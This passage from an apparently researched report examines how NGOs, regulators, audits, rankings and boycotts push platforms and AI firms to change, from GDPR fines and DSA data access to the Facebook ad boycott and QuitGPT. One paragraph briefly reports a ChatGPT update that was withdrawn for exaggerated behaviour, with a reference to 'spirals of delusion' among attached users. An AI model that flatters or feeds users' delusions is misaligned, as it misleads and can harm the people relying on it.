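Appeals can also reduce a fine. Norway's data protection authority first set a fine of almost €10 million for the dating app Grindr, which noyb and the Norwegian Consumer Council had accused of passing users' data to advertisers. The final amount was €5.8 million.

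noyb's largest wins also depended on other regulators overruling the Irish one. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board overturned the Irish authority's first draft decision on Meta's advertising, and the €395 million fine followed within weeks. According to noyb, the €1.2 billion case took the same detour. Ayres and Braithwaite gave outside groups the right to sue in case a regulator grew too lenient. Here the other national authorities did the overruling, after a complaint from an NGO had started the case. When an authority does nothing at all, noyb sometimes sues it, as it did in Sweden over a complaint against Spotify that the authority had left undecided for years.

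A large share of GDPR fines, by value, followed complaints from NGOs. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) puts all GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023 at €4.29 billion, of which €1.69 billion, or almost 40 per cent, came from its own cases. Its annual average for Luxembourg works out to €746 million over the six years, so the total includes the Amazon fine. Adding that fine to noyb's share brings the proportion that followed complaints from two NGOs to about 57 per cent.

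That figure overstates what the groups contributed. GDPR fines can rise with turnover, and noyb deliberately goes after the biggest companies, so a few cases can dominate the total. Some of these companies would surely have faced an investigation without a complaint. Claims of credit also overlap, since both noyb and La Quadrature du Net say their complaints led to the French authority's €50 million fine on Google. Still, the figures show that small organisations found many of the most serious breaches of the law.

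Later totals are harder to compare. Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts fines from May 2018 to January 2026 at €7.1 billion, citing the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The *Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026), by the law firm CMS, counts only a little over €6 billion by 1 March 2026. The higher total predates the annulment of Amazon's fine. noyb's €2 billion includes two fines from October 2026 and the €325 million fine against Google, which was based on the EU's separate rules on electronic privacy. Without those three fines, noyb's share of the €7.1 billion is about 24 per cent.

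### How seldom a case ends in a fine

Most complaints do not lead to a fine. The *Data Protection Day* analysis found that 1.3 per cent of cases before the EU's data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Those cases include investigations the authorities opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84 per cent, and the Netherlands had the lowest, at 0.03 per cent. Ireland's rate was 0.26 per cent.

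Schrems blames a lack of political will, and noyb points out that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a speeding ticket follows an offence that a camera or an officer has already recorded, whereas a complaint may be mistaken or trivial. Authorities can also end a case with an order or a settlement that fixes the problem. The share of cases that end in a fine also doesn't reflect the size of the fines. France fined companies in only 0.10 per cent of cases but imposed the €325 million fine on Google.

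noyb's own results put the rate in perspective. Its published list has 13 entries, set against about 480 cases that are no longer pending. That is under 3 per cent, from specialists who choose cases partly for their chance of success. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because one fine can settle several complaints, and some cases aimed at a court ruling and not at a fine. Even so, a company that learns of a complaint against it has little reason to expect a fine soon.

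Fines may influence even companies that never receive one. In a 2024 noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4 per cent said that a decision fining their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5 per cent said the same of fines on other organisations. Strict enforcement makes these respondents' work more important, which may colour their answers, but they also see first-hand how managers react.

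### Complying without giving much up

A company can comply with an order and still keep most of the business the order threatened. The January 2023 decision against Meta barred it from using personal data for adverts without first asking users. Later that year, Meta introduced a "pay or okay" system on Facebook and Instagram, which requires users to either accept tracking or pay to avoid it. noyb says such systems produce consent rates of up to 99.9 per cent.

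In noyb's survey, only about two people in ten said they agreed with companies collecting and analysing their data, but about nine in ten agreed to tracking when the alternative was to pay. When they were also offered adverts without tracking, seven in ten chose that. noyb published the survey as part of its campaign against systems that make people pay to avoid tracking, so there is reason for some caution about the exact numbers. Still, the gap between what people want and what they accept is too wide to come from the survey's wording alone.

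Amazon's change of practice may not have hurt its business much either. For years it had told the courts that asking for consent could not really replace its old system, because it would limit the data available for targeting. After the change, it did not argue that its advertising worked less well, and the judges counted this against it. A company can go on showing targeted adverts to nearly everyone even if a privacy group wins the legal argument.

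The Dutch feed order is harder to get round in this way because the judge specified what must happen on the screen. GDPR decisions more often settle the legal basis on which a company may use data and let the company design the question it asks users.

### Cases that governments brought

Governments can also start cases without waiting for an NGO, and they can usually threaten heavier penalties. On 1 December 2026, facing a possible EU fine, Meta promised to let Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20 (Kitson, 2026, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*). Like the Dutch change, this one would remove obstacles that Meta had put in the way of a legal right, but Meta has not yet carried it out.

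In the United States, state attorneys general sued Meta over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health and settled in August 2026. Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is about 14 days of revenue and more than 800 times the maximum penalty in the Dutch case. Without the charge, Meta's operating profit for the quarter would have been higher than a year earlier.

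### How far each case got

The cases reached different steps on the ladder described earlier: public attention, a rule or order, a changed product, and a change that lasts and spreads.

| Case | Who started it | Who could compel the company | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram | Bits of Freedom | Dutch courts | Third, for Dutch users only |
| Amazon's targeted adverts | La Quadrature du Net and 10,000 people | Luxembourg's regulator and courts | Third, with a start on the fourth because the case covered the EU |
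| Meta's use of data for adverts | noyb | Irish regulator, after the European Board overruled it | Third, through "pay or okay" |
| Two-click reporting | European Commission | European Commission | Second, with a promise to reach the third |
| Teenagers' mental health | US state attorneys general | US courts | Second, with a settlement |

Every case relied on a court or public authority for enforcement. But in the cases over feeds and adverts, an NGO acted first, and there is no sign that an official was about to act. The CNPD opened its Amazon investigation almost a year after the complaint. The Dutch judge ruled on Meta's feed seven months before the Irish regulator began its inquiries.

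The Dutch suit changed two services in one country within months, while the Amazon complaint took more than seven years, from filing to confirmed compliance, but changed advertising across the EU. noyb hopes to combine the speed of a lawsuit with the reach of a complaint by using collective redress. Under this EU procedure, an approved non-profit can sue in any member state on behalf of thousands or millions of people. noyb is approved in Austria and Ireland, and in 2025 it began preparing its first case, against the Austrian credit agency CRIF. Such a suit avoids the GDPR's cross-border procedure between authorities and can seek compensation for everyone affected, so a loss could cost a company far more than the capped penalties in the Dutch case. noyb now regards collective redress as its main new method, which fits the preference for litigation that Correia de Carvalho and Griffin found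 among NGO staff.

Lawmakers can also take away the rights these cases rely on. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would let companies train and run AI systems on personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest", the same justification the Luxembourg judges rejected for Amazon's adverts. In October 2026 noyb reported that member states had approved a change creating massive loopholes for AI companies. It had also counted more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament to the GDPR and related privacy rules. If the proposal becomes law in that form, a complaint like La Quadrature du Net's could fail against an AI company on the point that succeeded against Amazon.

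## How much outsiders can see of the algorithms

Bits of Freedom could demonstrate its complaint against Meta on an ordinary phone, but most suspicions about ranking are harder to check. A user who thinks a feed favours one party, or pushes diet videos at teenagers, sees only one feed and cannot tell whether the software or their own habits produced it.

A company has little control over the size of fines or judges' readiness to act, but it has a good deal of control over the chance that somebody finds a breach (p in the compliance inequality set out earlier), because it decides which tools outsiders may use to study its service and can often withdraw them.

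Poor evidence also leads to false accusations. Ulrike Klinger, of the University of Amsterdam, thinks that an earlier shortage of data let a moral panic about "filter bubbles" drive both public debate and research. Filter bubbles are feeds that supposedly show people only what they already believe. Ayres and Braithwaite's game similarly predicts that a group without information will make false accusations.

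### Six kinds of evidence

| Source | What it shows about ranking | What it leaves hidden | How the company can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the software serves to a profile that the tester controls | What people with years of history on the service get | Delete the accounts as fakes |
| Scraping (copying public pages in bulk) | Which posts exist, with their visible counts of likes and views | Who saw each post, and why | Ban it in the terms of service, block it or sue |
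| Data donated by users | The feeds that real people received | The feeds of everyone who did not volunteer | Change the app so that the collecting tool fails, or threaten its makers |
| Public ad libraries | Which adverts ran, who paid and how many people saw them | Why the software chose those people | Make the library slow or hard to search |
| Company research interfaces | Public posts in large volumes | Whatever the company leaves out | Charge for access, refuse applicants or withdraw the tool |
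| Internal data for vetted researchers | Possibly what each user saw, and the results of the company's own experiments | Anything the researcher did not know to ask for | Contest the request on grounds of security or trade secrets |

Klinger separates public data, such as politicians' posts, from exposure data, which record what people saw. Because a ranking system determines exposure, even an archive of every public post may not show the system's effect. Scraping and research interfaces are therefore weaker tools than the amount of data they collect suggests, which is why researchers still run test accounts.

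### A test-account audit in numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether a video app favours one of two parties (the figures are invented, but the method is standard). They open 40 accounts with the same age, city and type of phone. Twenty watch Party A's videos for a day, and the other twenty watch Party B's. Each account then plays the next 200 videos the app recommends, and the researchers label each video by the party it supports. Videos supporting the account's own party make up 30 per cent of recommendations for the A accounts and 26 per cent for the B accounts.

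If the 4,000 videos in each group were independent draws, the gap between the groups would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of one percentage point. Chance would then produce a gap of at least four points less than once in ten thousand audits.

But the videos are not independent. The app chooses each one partly in response to what the account has already watched, and it may have put the account into one of the company's own experiments. Statisticians correct for this with a multiplier called the design effect:

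D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of videos per account, and r, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike the videos within one account are. When m is 200, D is about 11 even if r is only 0.05, so the 4,000 videos carry as much information as about 365 independent ones. The standard error grows to 3.3 points, and a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Watching more videos per account barely helps, since the standard error is still 3.2 points at 1,000 videos each. The researchers need more accounts, about 108 on each side, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. If the company then identifies half of the accounts as fake and deletes them, that chance falls to about 50 per cent. Ordinary security work can therefore spoil an audit even if nobody at the company intends it to.

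If the larger audit confirms the gap, the reason may simply be that Party A's supporters post more, or make videos that more people watch to the end. Comparing the results with the feed without profiling, which EU law requires, helps a little to test this. If that feed also shows more of Party A's videos, supply or general popularity may explain the gap. If it shows equal numbers, profiling becomes a more likely cause. Even then, the audit covers only one city in one month, using accounts that did not behave like real people.

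The larger audit would also leave the researchers with 43,200 videos to label, which few NGOs could do by hand.

### Copying pages and collecting feeds

Software can do much of the labelling, but small groups have had trouble running it. *Civil Society in the Loop* (Pustet, Steffen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that a Berlin university is developing with the NGO democ to monitor anti-democratic movements on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. The tool searches the channels and labels each post as a conspiracy theory or not, and staff correct the labels. Staff are more likely to object to a wrong label than to confirm a right one, so their corrections give a skewed picture of the tool's accuracy. Most small groups also lack the hardware to run large language models, and sending the posts to an outside company raises privacy problems.

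Telegram's public channels are fairly easy to copy, but X has aggressively sued researchers over data collection. A group that signs X's terms to get official access may increase its legal risk if it also scrapes the site.

Volunteers can supply data that scraping cannot reach, either by installing a browser add-on that records their feed or by requesting their own data from the company and passing it on. Since volunteers are seldom typical users, this data can show that something happened to real people but is a poor guide to how common it is. AlgorithmWatch used such an add-on to study Instagram, and ended the project in 2021 after Facebook threatened it. The legal right to request one's own data is harder for a company to block, though enforcement can be slow. A complaint by noyb that Netflix had not properly answered such requests took almost six years to produce a fine.

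### Research interfaces and the fine on X

For years many researchers relied on interfaces that the companies offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was lead author of a British taskforce's report on access to social media data, which concluded that researchers in Britain still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

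Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the EU's DSA has required very large services to give eligible researchers access to public data without undue delay. NGOs can request this data themselves because applicants do not need a university post.

Snurblog, the blog of the media scholar Axel Bruns, reports that X had refused about three-quarters of researchers' applications for data, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters. The figures come from a tracker at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, to which researchers report their own results. However, researchers have found TikTok's interface incomplete and full of errors. Faulty data may be worse for an NGO than a refusal, because the NGO can at least complain about a refusal. AlgorithmWatch also found numerous faults in a transparency tool that Meta built for the European Parliament elections.

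In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One breach was selling blue checkmarks in a way that misled users about who was behind an account. The others concerned X's advertising library and its treatment of researchers, and the treatment of researchers accounted for €40 million of the fine. A committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the decision by subpoena and published it in January 2026 as supposed proof of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026) used the decision in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* to reconstruct how X had handled researchers' applications for data. Both work professionally on data access, and Marsh heads technical research at AlgorithmWatch, whose application X had rejected.

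For the first five months of its duty to give researchers access to data, X had no process for assessing requests and granted none. It told the Commission that three employees worked on requests part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of them. Staff would ask an applicant for more detail on one point and then reject the application on another. X sometimes took over a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It also rejected researchers based outside the EU, and projects that were not "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. Anyone could buy the same access for $5,000 a month.

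The Commission rejected these restrictions. It held that a study of elections worldwide can count as research on risks in the EU, that applicants need not live there, and that X may not ban eligible researchers from scraping public pages. These researchers do not have to ask first, though X can block them until they prove they qualify.

The people Correia de Carvalho and Griffin interviewed often did not know whether the Commission had used their evidence. The decision also helps to answer that question, since its reasoning cites many of the researchers' complaints and draws on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts. Without rejected applicants who kept their correspondence, the Commission would have had much less evidence.

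X then had to propose remedies. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the company promised free access for eligible researchers, faster screening and terms that no longer prohibit them from scraping. It also promised an advertising library with better search, quicker responses and more information about each advert. The national regulators' joint board judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted it anyway on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out. If X meets that deadline, researchers will get this access more than three years after the law entitled them to it.

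X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the United States applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). So far the case has reached the second step of the ladder, a rule or order, with a promise of the third.

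Other companies have fought the duty to publish their adverts. Amazon persuaded a court to suspend the duty while it contested its place in the DSA's strictest tier, but the Commission appealed and the EU's Court of Justice overturned the suspension. Pornhub and XVideos sought similar delays and failed.

In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the researchers who run the Weizenbaum tracker made a more ambitious request under the public-data rule. They jointly asked platforms for daily lists of the most viral posts in each member state, to be shared among several organisations. These lists would give outsiders a better idea of what users see than an ordinary archive does, although a post can go viral because people share it as well as because the software promotes it. The platforms decide whether to grant the request, and AlgorithmWatch said it would challenge a refusal.

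### Internal data for vetted researchers

A separate rule, Article 40(4), covers data that the companies do not publish. Researchers have been able to apply since 28 October 2025. They can start with the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the company has its EU base, usually the Irish one, decides. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must

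- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that they need the data, for the period requested, and that the request is proportionate;
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
- undertake to publish the results free of charge.

Two computer scientists and a lawyer from Dutch universities applied on the first day, to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the posts they asked for were public but hard to collect through TikTok's interface. They also asked for unpublished material, including records of posts shared outside the app, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

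The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that the applicants had failed five of the seven conditions. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) explains why. The applicants could not even prove that they were university researchers, because they had sent documents in a language the regulator does not accept. A favourable opinion from the Dutch regulator would not have bound the Irish one. Two of the three applicants had already taken part in a pilot exercise on this procedure.

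They do not mainly blame the regulator. They see an application as a legal procedure that a university should run with its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer, and they think anyone asking for such sensitive records should expect a heavy burden of proof. That is a fair defence of the rules, but it puts the route out of reach of most NGOs, which have no such staff. The DSA's preamble allows for civil society groups that do scientific research, but a group with six staff would struggle to meet a standard that a team from two universities missed.

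By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for platform data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said the next day that no researcher had yet obtained data, Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, more than ten months after this route to data opened, according to notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

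Weller said applicants must answer several rounds of questions before regulators consider an approval, and must apply separately for each platform. Applicants must name the data they want without knowing what the company holds. The DSA requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these superficial. Researchers have asked for the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries versions of its software on random groups of users. These results would be better evidence about a ranking system than anything from a test account, because the users are real and the company has already run the experiment. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and AlgorithmWatch expects many such disputes.

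It is too early to dismiss the route. Scott (2026), in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, points out that the GDPR took at least five years to produce changes the public could see. But the present timetable is too slow to help a group worried about an election. The Dutch team's refusal came about fifteen months after the Romanian vote.

### Reports that companies write and audits they buy

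Much of what outsiders can read about systemic risks comes from the companies, which must assess those risks every year. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an NGO that works on civic freedoms, reviewed the risk assessment reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube produced between 2023 and 2025. Its *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) concludes that the reports, in their present form, are unlikely to give outsiders much insight into what the platforms do to reduce risks.

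ECNL found that the companies' reports made vague declarations instead of naming specific risks, and made claims without the information needed to check them. It thought the companies took less care over harm to fundamental rights than over other dangers, and paid uneven attention to the EU's languages and countries. It also asked them to explain which outside groups they had consulted, what those groups said and what changed as a result. ECNL belongs to a coalition that lobbies for stronger assessments, so its standard is demanding. But readers can test its main complaint by taking any claim in a report and looking for the figure behind it.

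The assessments may still influence decisions inside a company. TikTok's decision not to offer its Lite Rewards programme in the EU because of the risks is one of the DSA's few early successes, according to AlgorithmWatch. But the Commission had already opened a case by then, so the decision is weak evidence that the published reports are useful.

Auditors see more than the public does, but under Article 37 of the DSA each company must pay for its own yearly audit and may choose the firm. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and bars auditors who have served the same company for more than ten consecutive years. A firm that hopes to keep a client for ten years still has some reason to soften its criticism.

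The results do not look like those of a captive profession. In 2025, 19 of the 21 services whose reports came out received a negative overall opinion, according to figures in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Looked at duty by duty, the picture is much milder:

| Opinions on individual duties | 2024 audits | 2025 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
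| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of figures are consistent if a single failed duty is enough for a negative overall verdict. If an auditor gives 40 separate opinions and each has a 6 per cent chance of being negative, fewer than one company in ten would get through without a failure. Negative opinions may have halved because companies are complying better, or because auditors have become more comfortable with their clients. The figures, which come from the accounting firm KPMG, don't show which explanation is right.

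The duty an audit tests also limits what the audit can reveal. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for assessing risks to elections without the public learning anything about what its feed did during an election. The national regulators' objections to X's plan were largely about its proposed audit, so officials evidently do not consider an outside firm's approval enough.

### Leaks, subpoenas and court files

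Some of the most revealing evidence about platforms has come from leaks, lawsuits and subpoenas rather than any right of access. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists and American authorities thousands of internal documents, including the company's own research on how Instagram made some teenage girls feel about their bodies. Outside researchers had argued about that question for years without the company's data. American lawsuits can also bring internal documents to light, because each side must hand over relevant documents and judges sometimes unseal them. The details of X's treatment of researchers also became public early because politicians who wanted to discredit the law X had broken issued a subpoena.

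The results so far support the sceptics of formal access. One former employee has revealed more to the public about Meta than the Article 40(4) procedure has about any company. Internal documents can also show what managers knew, which test accounts cannot. That matters in cases like Amazon's, which depended on negligence, because emails or memos are the obvious place to look for evidence of it.

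But NGOs cannot control when leaks happen or what they reveal. An NGO that suspects a fault in a feed today may wait years for an employee who has the right documents and is willing to risk copying them. Companies can also respond to leaks by restricting who sees internal research or by doing less of it. A company that never studies the harm its product causes has no findings to leak, so relying on leaks alone would penalise companies that do. With formal access, applicants must instead know what to ask for, and leaked documents are one of the few ways to find out what a company records.

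Past documents also cannot show whether a remedy works. Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health, which still awaited court approval in September 2026, includes default time limits and restrictions on late-night use. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether these measures help. That will depend on access to current records of when teenagers use the apps. Meta holds these records, and without them outsiders could collect the data only from the phones of teenagers willing to share it.

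## Whether publicity, boycotts and consultation work without legal force

A group that has evidence against a platform but no law to cite can still publish the evidence, ask the company's customers to leave, or accept an invitation to talk. No court or regulator enforces the group's demands, so the company risks only its reputation and some of its revenue. Companies have sometimes changed course within days under this pressure. Whether a change lasted seems to have depended more on what it cost the company to maintain than on how strong the pressure was.

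### Naming the companies

In early 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found that it made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The published results named the three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the Chinese maker of Face++). *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second round of tests from August 2018.

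All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The second round also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50 per cent, although their overall error rates were 8.66 and 6.60 per cent.

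Software companies release updates all the time, so new versions within seven months are weak evidence that the audit prompted them. The largest improvement came for the group the audit had highlighted, which is stronger evidence. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because Raji and Buolamwini tested those two only once and so could not tell whether they were improving too.

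Amazon's response makes the case stronger. It also released a new version after the follow-up named it. *Saving Face* (2020) reports tests on a different set of photographs, in which Amazon's error rates for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women differed by half a percentage point. The gap was a quarter of a point for Microsoft and 19.1 points for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. The results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the photographs differ, but Amazon went from trailing its competitors to performing close to the best after researchers named it.

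The same tests found large gaps at Amazon and Microsoft on other tasks, and *Saving Face* suggests that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested in public. If so, an auditor's choice of what to measure also determines what a company fixes.

Conditions favoured the auditors here. The fault could be expressed as a single number, and the suppliers sold to other businesses, which could presumably buy from a competitor. The repair also made the product more accurate and cost nothing to keep once a company had paid for it, so none of them had a reason to reverse it.

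Complaints from ordinary users can work in the same way, without any organisation behind them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts two cases from 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a week because many users said the chatbot's exaggerated behaviour had made it unusable. Later, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users attached to the older model objected, and OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers. But those customers wanted something the company could profitably sell them, whereas an NGO worried about people's attachment to chatbots would have asked it to keep the model withdrawn.

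### Scoring the companies every year

An annual ranking is supposed to keep up pressure beyond the one round of bad publicity that a single audit produces, and it also allows a check on whether gains last. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, three times since 2023. Each developer can earn up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it discloses, such as the sources of its training data or the energy it used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

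| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers collected what was already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The developers submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven developers submitted reports, and the researchers collected the rest |

The researchers were at least partly responsible for the improvement in 2024. They asked the developers for reports, and the average developer released new information on 16.6 of the 100 points. Some developers set up internal procedures to produce the reports. No law required this, and so many companies probably would not have published the same kinds of facts in the same few months if nobody had asked.

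Most of the gain had disappeared a year later. The drop is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition used new and often more specific questions and included developers such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. Low-scoring newcomers cannot explain all of it, however, because Wan and colleagues list six developers that lost points between 2024 and 2025, from 2 at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at the French firm Mistral. The six lost 15.5 points on average, nearly as much as the fall in the overall average. The list leaves out any developer that improved, and some of the losses must come from the harder questions. Mistral also stopped submitting a report, so the researchers could score it only on information they found themselves.

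Scores fell partly because developers stopped disclosing some information. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. Among the six developers that appear in all three editions, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Its score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

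Unlike improving a face classifier, being transparent takes new work and brings new risks with every model. Someone must collect the figures, and publishing them may help competitors or, if they concern training data, people suing over copyright. A company that no longer sees a benefit can leave them out next time. IBM, the top scorer in 2025 with 95 points, sells mainly to other businesses, as do the next two developers in the ranking. Large corporate buyers may well ask for such information, though the ranking cannot show whether they do.

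Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a high one. xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored only 14 each, so not every company is trying to avoid the bottom.

Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that had not, though this may only mean that more open companies were readier to sign. Wan and colleagues also say that policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. If so, the ranking may have its most lasting effect through a law, which companies must follow even after they lose interest.

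### The advertisers' boycott of Facebook

Publicity costs a company money only if customers act on it. Facebook's users pay nothing, so in June 2020 a coalition of American civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer had set off protests across the country, and Facebook had left up posts by Donald Trump about them that other platforms treated more strictly. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025) reconstructs the campaign, which the coalition called Stop Hate for Profit, from more than 100 documents and eight interviews.

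About 1,100 advertisers, 200 of them major corporations, joined the Facebook boycott, at a time when Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers (Hsu and Lutz, 2020, *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*, New York Times). The 100 biggest spenders bought $221.4 million of adverts between 1 and 29 July, which was 12 per cent, or about $30 million, less than before. Some of that drop probably reflects pandemic budget cuts.

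Facebook's revenue for the quarter that included July rose by 22 per cent to $21.5 billion, according to Fortune (2020). The $30 million was about 0.14 per cent of that. Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but not by enough to worry the company. According to the trade site Search Engine Land, the top 100 brands accounted for about 6 per cent of Facebook's advertising revenue, so the company would have kept about 94 per cent even if all of them had left. Facebook lost roughly $60 billion in market value at first, but its shares had fully recovered by the time of its next results.

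Facebook could spare a thousand customers, so it fitted Galbraith's exception for sellers who can do without any one of them. Twitter was more exposed. eMarketer's *Despite media attention, this summer's Facebook ad boycott* reports that the same protests cut Twitter's advertising revenue by 15 per cent in the last three weeks of June compared with a year earlier, before it recovered in the next quarter.

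Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told staff that the company would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue", but it did change some of them. According to Everything PR News, Facebook extended its hate speech rules to adverts, promised to label politicians' posts that broke its rules but stayed up, and widened its rules against voter suppression. Over the following months it also banned Holocaust denial, removed groups linked to the extremist Boogaloo movement, and created a senior civil rights role.

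The organisers claimed these as victories, but other pressures could also explain the changes. Facebook was facing a presidential election, street protests and anger over Trump's posts, and other platforms had already acted against similar content. Hill cautiously concludes that the boycott added to the public criticism that motivated the changes. That seems about right, since the money involved was too small to matter and any effect the campaign had came through publicity.

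The advertisers had their own reasons for joining, which also limited how long they would stay. One participant told Hill that staff were pressing companies to show where they stood, especially those that had been slow to respond to the protests. Reporters praised the boycotters at first, then began to ask which of them were still buying adverts through Facebook's other tools. Most returned after July. Unilever, the consumer goods company, kept its advertising off Facebook for the rest of 2020, but it had made that decision separately.

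An earlier boycott had produced a bigger change. In 2017 Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and other brands stopped advertising on YouTube after a journalist found their adverts next to videos linked to terrorist groups. YouTube blocked more keywords and made it harder for small channels to earn money. This boycott had more effect because the companies were protecting their own reputations, and some stayed away for a year. But they wanted to avoid any awkward material, and researchers have since argued that such standards reduced the income of journalists, activists and LGBT creators. Civil society groups that rely on advertisers to put pressure on platforms may therefore also get the restrictions advertisers want.

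By early 2025 both X and Meta had loosened their definitions of hateful conduct. Speech rules need staff to enforce them for as long as they exist, and can become a political liability when the government changes. Facebook's 2020 concessions had little to protect them once the organisers stopped campaigning.

### Leaving ChatGPT

A chatbot should be easier to boycott than Facebook because its users don't have to leave their friends behind, some pay a subscription, and several rivals offer much the same service. A campaign called QuitGPT tested this in 2026.

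The QuitGPT boycott started in January and took off at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the US military's classified systems. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had called OpenAI's rival Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it would not accept a contract without explicit limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a single day, according to Sensor Tower figures in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Downloads fell by 13 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude went to the top of Apple's app chart.

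OpenAI announced new terms for its Pentagon contract on 2 March, three days after reaching the deal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had approached the Pentagon to reopen the contract. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the military may not intentionally use the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The earlier text had mentioned only private information. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that would have left out location and browsing records bought from data brokers.

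Some of OpenAI's staff complained too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that many employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that one researcher wrote publicly that he did not think the deal had been worth it. Lawyers outside the company had pointed out flaws in the surveillance terms. In a memo to staff, which he then shared on social media, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The staff may well have mattered more than the boycott, because they could withhold their labour, like the steelworkers in Galbraith's example, and an AI company can replace subscribers more easily than experienced researchers.

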